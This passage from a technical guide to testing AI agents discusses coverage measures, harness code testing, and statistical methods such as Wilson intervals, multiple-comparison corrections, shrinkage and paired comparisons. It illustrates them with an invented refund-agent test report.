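*AgentAssay* also proposes coverage measures that a tester can calculate from recorded runs. Tool coverage is the share of available tools that the agent called at least once. Model coverage is the share of intended language models that the tester has tried with the agent.

Path coverage is harder to calculate because nobody knows how many paths exist. A path here is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. *AgentAssay* borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If the runs show d distinct paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is

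d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 20 runs of the refund agent show 12 distinct paths, eight seen once and two seen twice. The estimated total is 12 + 64/4 = 28, so path coverage is 12/28, or 43%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 81/4 = 33.25 and coverage falls to 39%, even though the tester has seen more paths. Coverage falls because another path seen only once suggests that many more remain unseen. *AgentAssay* notes that this effect fades as the number of observed paths grows.

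A fourth measure is based on the number of distinct states, or situations, the agent reaches during testing, with similar states counted as one. If the agent reaches s distinct states, the score is 1 − e^(−s/λ), where λ is the number of states the tester expects. A test set that reaches exactly λ states scores 63%. If the tester had expected half as many, the same runs would score 86%.

*AgentAssay* combines the five measures in a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, so that a test set with full tool coverage and no model coverage scores badly. A zero in any measure makes the whole score zero. The geometric mean also preserves the ranking of two test sets for the same agent if they share a denominator that is wrong by some factor, for example because the list of tools is too long.

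The combined number still has no clear meaning. Suppose the refund agent's tests score 80% for tools, 43% for paths, 63% for states, 50% for boundaries and 25% for models, because the tester has tried only one of four supported models. The geometric mean is 49%. If the shop then drops support for the three untested models, the mean rises to 64% with no new runs. Neither figure is a share of anything or a probability of finding a failure. The formula also gives doubling tool coverage from 50% to 100% the same value as doubling model coverage from 25% to 50%, though nothing suggests that these find equally many failures. A report is more useful if it gives the five measures separately and lists the tools and models that no test used.

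### Branches in the software around the model

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, sends it messages, interprets its replies, runs the tools it calls, stores its memory and controls the next step. Many agent failures could come from the harness, and testers can apply established measures of code coverage to it.

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches that they run. A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision. For example, the harness may check whether a reply contains a tool call. If so, it runs the tool, and if not, it shows the reply to the customer. If every reply in the tests contains a tool call, the tests cover only one of these two branches, so branch coverage for this check is 50%.

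In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents, focusing on code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of that code's lines and 41% of its branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent.

The team also sampled 700 decisions in this code and checked how many had every outcome tested:

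| What the decision controls | Every outcome tested | No outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a tool request | 63 of 165 (38%) | 64 of 165 (39%) |
| Orchestration, such as what happens next | 14 of 98 (14%) | 62 of 98 (63%) |
| All 700 sampled decisions | 26% | 50% |

Tool requests follow a fixed format, so a developer can easily write valid ones and vary them. An orchestration decision may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, so a test of it has to recreate that history.

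Closing these gaps takes fewer resources than closing gaps in the agent's conversations, because a tester can give the harness prewritten replies. Such a test needs no model calls and usually gives the same result every time, so one run per case is enough. A covering array could supply the cases, with reply format, memory state and tool result as factors.

However, a test can run code without checking its result. For instance, it might run the branch that issues a refund but never check the amount. Xiong and colleagues planted artificial faults in the code that depends on model output, and the existing tests caught 33.6% of them on average. For another 25.9%, the tests ran the faulty code but still passed.

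### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

All these methods rely on the assumption that tests with higher coverage find more failures. *AgentAssay* states this assumption as a proposition and cites an experiment as validation, but that experiment reports only token counts, costs and response times. In a later experiment, every model passed every run, so there were no failures to find. Tests with deliberately damaged agents are still to come.

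Hui and colleagues report no correlation either. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6%, but the number of behavioural failures found rose from 56 to 67. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the logs, and the team attributes the extra failures to its better judgement. It measured the coverage too, which makes the coverage scores hard to compare between models.

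In the figures Xiong and colleagues published for ten agents, branch coverage of the harness code has a correlation of 0.95 with the share of planted faults caught. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a test can't catch a fault in code it never runs. The projects also differ in how carefully their developers test, and more careful testing could raise both coverage and the share of faults caught.

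The team's own test generator, HarnessTester, reached more code than general-purpose tools and found more real bugs. Given the locations of 250 old bugs but no descriptions, it exposed 43 (17%), while the best general-purpose tools exposed 2. HarnessTester gives the model guidance and code that help it build realistic test conditions. Without this help, it covered less code and found only 15 of the bugs, so the realistic conditions may explain both the higher coverage and the extra bugs.

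*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines whether coverage predicts how well tests find bugs in ordinary software. In the study, 11 language models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Some coverage measures helped to predict which model's tests would catch the bug when the models worked from the corrected code, but coverage did not predict this reliably when they worked from the buggy code.

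The mistyped refund deadline from the section on boundary tests, `days < 30` instead of `days <= 30`, shows how this can happen. A model that reads only this code may write one test expecting a refund on day 29 and another expecting a refusal on day 30. Both tests pass and branch coverage is 100%, but the second test would fail if someone fixed the bug. FLARE has a similar weakness because it takes its specification from the application's own code and prompts. If a prompt gives the wrong deadline, an agent that follows it will look correct.

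Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests found that coverage predicted little when they compared test sets of equal size. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that size explained their correlations, so it is still unclear how much coverage predicts for agents.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing neural networks, because almost every input runs through the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It called this a good measure of how thorough a test is. As evidence that the measure doesn't easily reach 100%, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

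Later studies mostly counted against neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided methods and summarises the wider evidence. One study attributed the success of high-coverage tests largely to adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. It found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the error rate on natural inputs. Another study questioned neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, partly because raising it could make the inputs less natural.

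Some other measures did better. Among test sets of equal size, those that found more errors also had higher surprise coverage, which is based on how much the inputs differ from the training data. So a coverage measure can predict failures, but each measure needs separate evidence that it does.

Tool calls and action paths are closer to an agent's task than neuron activations are, which gives some reason to hope that covering them helps find failures. To test this directly, a tester could start with a large pool of recorded runs with confirmed failures and draw many sets of runs with the same size and mix of tasks. The tester would then calculate each set's coverage and count its distinct failures. If high-coverage sets contained no more distinct failures than the others, there would be little reason to choose tests to increase coverage.

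### Paths that real use never takes

Most simulated customers are too cooperative, so tests leave out the confused and stubborn ones who cause trouble. But asking the simulator for more challenging replies can produce conversations that would never happen.

A changed reply can also make the scoring wrong. Suppose the task is to cancel a booking, and the run passes only if the database ends with that booking cancelled. If the simulated customer decides to keep the booking, an agent that does as the customer asks will fail. Nakash and colleagues checked for such drift on the airline tasks by having a language model compare messages with the task's purpose. The model flagged 25% of DIVERT's replies and 28% of the original simulator's as missing that purpose. DIVERT didn't make drift worse, but both rates are high enough to affect the failure counts. The model received each message without the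 rest of the conversation, so some of the flagged messages may be harmless.

Simulated tools cause the same problem. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 50 cases in which HarnessTester appeared to detect an old bug, and 7 were false alarms. In one, the test left out a command that every real tool request must contain, then expected the harness to handle the omission in a way nobody had promised. FLARE raises a related doubt because it changes the model and temperature, so a failure may occur only in a version of the system that nobody intends to run.

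Before reporting a suspicious path, a tester can check whether it could happen in real use. Simulated tool results should follow the real tool's format, and recorded results are safer. The tester can check customer replies against the logs and with support staff, as for generated scenarios. But a failure that doesn't appear in the logs can still be harmful. Honest customers may rarely give a false insurance number, but once someone learns that it works, others can use it deliberately.

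## Estimating failure rates by region and reporting them

Whichever method chose the runs, the tester ends up with a count of successes for each region, often out of only ten runs. If nine of the ten succeeded, the true success rate could easily be 65% or 97%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of runs, but it works badly for small n. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

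[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |

The textbook interval can extend above 100%, and it has zero width after ten successes in ten runs. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at all the sample sizes tried, and so did intervals from a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1 for s successes in n runs. For nine successes in ten runs, the Beta interval is 59% to 98%, almost the same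 as Wilson's.

### The worst of many regions

Testers tend to look first at the region with the lowest measured success rate, but that region often ranks lowest only by chance. Suppose 20 regions all have a true success rate of 90% and get ten runs each. Each has a 7% chance of seven or fewer successes, so the chance that at least one does that badly is 1 − 0.93^20, or 77%. On average, the worst of the 20 has about seven successes.

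The best remedy is to run the suspect region again and count only the new runs, as with retried failures in adaptive testing. Suppose the tester runs it 30 more times and confirms the problem if at least eight runs fail. A region with a true failure rate of 10% has a 0.8% chance of being confirmed as a problem, while one with a true rate of 40% has a 96% chance.

If fresh runs are impractical, the tester can require stronger evidence from the first runs before flagging a stratum. For each stratum, the p-value is the probability of seeing at least the observed number of failures if the true failure rate is at the acceptable limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of strata, so the threshold for 20 strata is 0.25%. With ten runs per stratum and a limit of 10%, a stratum needs at least five failures to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm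 across the 20 strata to about 3%, but a stratum that fails 30% of the time has only a 15% chance of being flagged.

Two other corrections lose less statistical power. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, flagging strata until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it across tests on six benchmarks. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k · 5%/20, then flags the k strata with the smallest p-values. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata to 5%, rather than limiting the chance of any false alarm.

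For example, suppose each of the 20 strata gets 20 runs, and one has seven failures, four have six and the rest have fewer. The p-values are 0.24% for seven failures and 1.1% for six. Holm's method flags only the stratum with seven failures, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening that is followed by fresh runs.

The tester should decide beforehand which comparisons are primary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its primary tests and labelled the others exploratory. If the tester tries many ways of dividing the input space but corrects only for the final one, the correction no longer controls the false discovery rate.

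### Pooling results across regions

Another way to get more from ten runs is to use the results from other regions. A hierarchical model assumes that the regions' true success rates come from a common distribution, which the tester fits to all the results at once. If this is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate for a region with s successes in n runs is

(s + α) / (n + α + β)

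Suppose the fit gives α = 18 and β = 2, a distribution with an average of 90%. This has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary runs, 18 of them successful, to every region. A region with five successes in ten runs then gets an estimate of 23/30, or 77%, instead of 50%. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage".

Shrinkage helps ordinary regions and harms the estimates for unusual ones. With ten runs per region, the typical (root-mean-square) errors in this example are:

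| True success rate of the region | Error of the raw rate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 80% | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 70% | 14.5 points | 14.2 points |
| 50% | 15.8 points | 27.2 points |

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states as a general rule that pooling helps most when the separate estimate is noisy and the true value is near the centre, and hurts most when the true value is far from the centre. A real failure region is far from the centre by definition. If the policy really succeeds half the time in the region with five successes in ten runs, the model's 95% interval of 60% to 90% excludes the true rate. A tester who requires a success rate of at least 70% would pass the region on its estimate of 77%. With more runs, the region's own data gradually outweigh the pull toward the centre. For example, 50 successes in 100 runs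 would give an estimate of 57%.

Shrinkage can still help choose which region to retest. A region with two successes in four runs looks worse than one with 24 in 40, but the shrunken estimates are 83% and 70%, so the second region is the better candidate for retesting. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which a treatment failed to help one subgroup. Shrunken estimates ranked that subgroup worst in 63% to 67% of the simulations, compared with 51% for separate estimates. If every region has the same number of runs, this simple model doesn't change their order.

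A more flexible distribution can reduce the harm. Suppose 90% of regions follow the distribution above and 10% form a bad group that follows a second one centred on 50% (α = β = 5). Five successes in ten runs are much more likely under the second distribution, so a region with that result has a 71% chance of belonging to the bad group, and its estimated success rate is 58%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits such mixtures to language models' results and uses the data to choose the number of groups. With few regions, the model may miss a rare bad group and shrink its results too far.

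### More configurations or more repeats

With a fixed number of runs, a tester can try many inputs once or fewer inputs several times. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true success rate between inputs and σ_w² the average variance between runs of the same input. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average over n randomly chosen inputs with T runs each:

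σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For a fixed total number of runs, nT, the second term stays the same, and only testing more inputs can lower the first. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², testing 100 inputs four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 inputs 40 times each. Going from 100 inputs to 400, with one run each, nearly halves it.

New inputs take work to write, however. If writing one costs c_s and running and judging it once costs c_r, the best number of repeats for estimating the average is

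T = √((c_s/c_r) · (σ_w²/σ_b²))

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* measured variances of 0.143 and 0.040. With those variances, a scenario that costs $50 to write and $5 to run and judge should get about two runs.

Tasks don't all need the same number of runs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, ran eight preliminary rounds of 42 tasks to find the 23 whose scores varied most. It then used four fixed layouts for each of those 23 tasks and one for each of the other 19. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than 126 runs spread evenly across the tasks. Each task counted once in the average, however many runs it had.

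Testing more inputs doesn't remove uncertainty from other sources, such as the software around a model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to see how reliably they rank agents. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its software, were very reliable, scoring 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of the models alone scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better with one piece of software than with another. With the same mix of software, adding any number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by at most about 0.10. A shop testing its own refund agent can avoid this problem by testing the complete system and limiting its claims to that system.

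### Error bars when inputs repeat

Repeated runs of one input are not independent evidence about other inputs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of 400 runs, made up of four runs on each of 100 inputs, and σ_b² is again five times σ_w². The right standard error depends on what the average should describe:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treating all 400 runs as independent | 2.3 points |
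| Average on these 100 inputs | 0.9 points |
| Average on all inputs of the same kind | 4.3 points |

The first figure is wrong for both purposes, although Mustahsan and colleagues recommend elsewhere in their paper using the formula that produces it for confidence intervals. Their variance formula above gives the third figure.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced the agency's report AI 800-3 in February 2026, calls the last two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST asks testers to state which one they mean. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when there isn't enough evidence that they would differ on new ones. NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a kind of hierarchical model that estimates each question's difficulty. In its analysis of 22 language models, these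 gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a separate draft, AI 800-2, which covers practices for automated benchmark tests.

Different inputs can also be related, as when ten scenarios all use the same customer account. Resampling whole groups is a simple way to allow for this. In their test of combined changes, Sawada and Kasahara drew 40 tasks at random from their 40, allowing repeats, and kept all ten starting states of each task drawn. They recalculated the result for each of 4,000 such draws and used the spread of the results as the interval. This method needs a fair number of groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with small, clustered samples, only a hierarchical model gave intervals with the right coverage.

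### Inputs that always fail and inputs that sometimes fail

A success rate of 50% in a region can mean that half the inputs always fail or that every input fails half the time. In the first case, the tester should look for a missing factor, a misunderstood rule or an impossible task. In the second, a retry may work, provided something can detect the failure and the first attempt did no harm.

Running each input twice is enough to tell these two cases apart for the region as a whole. Out of 20 inputs, none will succeed once and fail once in the first case, while about ten will in the second. Classifying a single input takes more runs. At 95% confidence, an input that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 45%, and one that fails 20 times in a row could have a rate as high as 14%.

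Repeated runs of the same task often give mixed results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others. NIST's announcement compares two sets of questions, one about a table of penguins and one about logical fallacies, on which language models scored about 83%. In the penguin set, the models were more consistent on each question and the differences between questions were larger than in the fallacy set.

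The intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), expresses this as a single number. It is 1 if every input always passes or always fails, and 0 if all inputs have the same success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 0.63 for GPT-5. They estimate σ_b² from the variance of the inputs' observed averages, which is reasonable with their 64 runs per question but gives too high a value with few runs. If every input has a 50% success rate, four runs each would give a correlation of about 0.2 instead of 0. Subtracting σ_w²/T from the observed variance corrects this.

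*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, measures consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that are closely related. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions.

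Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The breakdown by question type is more useful for finding a weak region, and it shows that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

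Consistency is also easy to overestimate from few runs. A policy that succeeds on an input 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding in all of five runs. A tester who then takes the success rate to be 100% would expect 60 successes in a row, although the true chance is less than one in 600,000. Tironi and colleagues reduced this error with a hierarchical model. On competition mathematics and science questions with five runs each, the model cut the average error in two measures of repeated success over 60 runs from 13–15 points to 1–7.

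Direct counting is better when there are at least as many runs as required successes. With s successes in m runs, the estimated chance of k successes in a row is C(s, k)/C(m, k), the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, four successes in five runs give an estimate of 6/10, or 60%, for two in a row.

### Comparing two policies on the same inputs

Two policies that face the same inputs can be compared input by input, which removes much of the variation due to difficulty. Suppose the shop tries an old and a new version of its refund agent on the same 100 scenarios, once each:

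| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 78 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 10 |

The success rates are 80% and 88%. If the tester treats them as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −2 to +18 points. The paired interval, which accounts for the agreement between most results, runs from about +1 to +15.

McNemar's test uses only the 12 scenarios where the versions' results differ. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed in any of these, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time.

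The two scenarios that only the old version passed may reveal new faults or may have failed by chance, so they need repeat runs before anyone attributes the failures to the update. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed their test around this problem in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They rewrote software projects without changing what the code does, then ran coding agents repeatedly on the original and rewritten versions of 54 bug-fixing tasks. Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 comparisons. The effect was concentrated in a small set of tasks, so an average drop would not describe most tasks well.

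### A model report for the refund agent

The results of a test campaign fit on about a page. Hsu and colleagues propose that such a record for a bank's agent should describe the deployed system, not just its model, and state what would make the record invalid. It should also include floors, minimum standards that a high average can't offset. A report for the refund agent could follow the same plan (all results are invented):

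| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent, model, tools and policy text, each with its version |
| Factors | Request type, deadline position, customer record, tool behaviour, user manner, language (648 configurations) |
| Exclusions | Orders of several items, gift-card payments, other languages |
| Judging | Software compares the final database with the correct outcome; a person checks 30 passing runs per tool behaviour |
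| Coverage | Pairwise array of 12 configurations, five runs each: 134 of 134 pairs, 233 of 528 triples (44%) |
| Weighted success rate | 94% (95% interval 88% to 97%), using shares from the shop's logs |
| Floor: never pay a refund twice | Failed in 3 of 100 runs with out-of-date data |
| Untested | 295 triples missing from the array, and everything under exclusions |
| Expires | When the model, tools or refund policy change |

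A second table gives the results by region. The shop defines a failure region as one where the agent fails more than 20% of the time.

| Region | Share of use | Successes | 95% interval | Failure region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools work normally | 95% | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | no |
| One time-out | 4% | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | undecided |
| Out-of-date data | 1% | 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | yes |
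| Out-of-date data, purchase date missing | part of the 1% | 9 of 30 fresh runs | 17% to 48% | yes |
| One time-out, pushy customer | part of the 4% | 27 of 30 fresh runs | 74% to 97% | undecided |

The tester found the last two regions in the pairwise array and retested them with new scenarios. The second did well in the new runs, but its interval still includes success rates below 80%, so the tester can't conclude that it is safe.

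The weighted rate uses only the first three rows: 0.95 × 95% + 0.04 × 80% + 0.01 × 50% = 94%. Its lower limit is the estimate minus the square root of Σ W_i²(p̂_i − l_i)², where W_i is each region's share of use, p̂_i its observed rate, and l_i its Wilson lower limit. The upper limit works the same way. The average excludes runs that the tester chose for the array or for retests, because they don't follow the mix of actual use.

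Reporting each region's share lets readers recalculate the average if use changes. If a fault in the order database raised the share of out-of-date data from 1% to 20%, and the other two regions stayed in the same proportion to each other, the same agent's success rate would be about 86%. This assumes that the mix of requests within each region stays the same.

The agent falls below the report's minimum despite its 94% average. Until someone fixes the fault, the shop could stop the agent from paying refunds when the data is out of date, and retest that region afterward.

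### How coverage figures can mislead

A developer can reach 100% coverage by choosing easy factors and levels. If the refund agent's table left out the level for out-of-date data, the number of pairs would fall from 134 to 119, and an array could still cover all of them. The report would lose its only failure regions, but the weighted success rate would stay at 94% because that level makes up only 1% of use. Readers should therefore check the factors and exclusions against past failures and complaints before looking at the coverage percentage.

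Faulty judging can also hide a failure region without affecting coverage. Suppose a language model judges the refund agent by its replies alone and misses 60% of the failures caused by out-of-date data, because the agent politely confirms a refund of the wrong amount. If the agent fails in 50% of runs with out-of-date data, the measured failure rate would be only 20%. An overall check of the judge might not reveal this, since such runs are rare in ordinary use. The tester should have people check some passing runs from every important region. If they check 30 passing runs in a region and find no missed failures, up to about 10% of the passes there could still be wrong.

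Developers who keep using one test set gradually fit their policy to it, even if they never train on it. Suppose they try 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 80%, run each on the same 50 inputs, and keep the best. If the scores vary independently, the winner will score about 90% on average. On fresh inputs, its score would return to about 80%, as with the retested regions.

Keeping some tests secret helps. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their questions. A NIST programme, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, tests models on data they have not seen, starting with large vision-language models. Even a secret set becomes less useful if developers see its scores after every change. Drawing new test inputs each round, as Ankile and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

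For a covering array, the tester can swap the levels within each factor, for example by exchanging "polite" and "pushy" throughout their column. The new array covers just as many pairs with different configurations. The tester also replaces the customer messages and orders. If some combinations are impossible, the tester has to check the swapped rows against the constraints.
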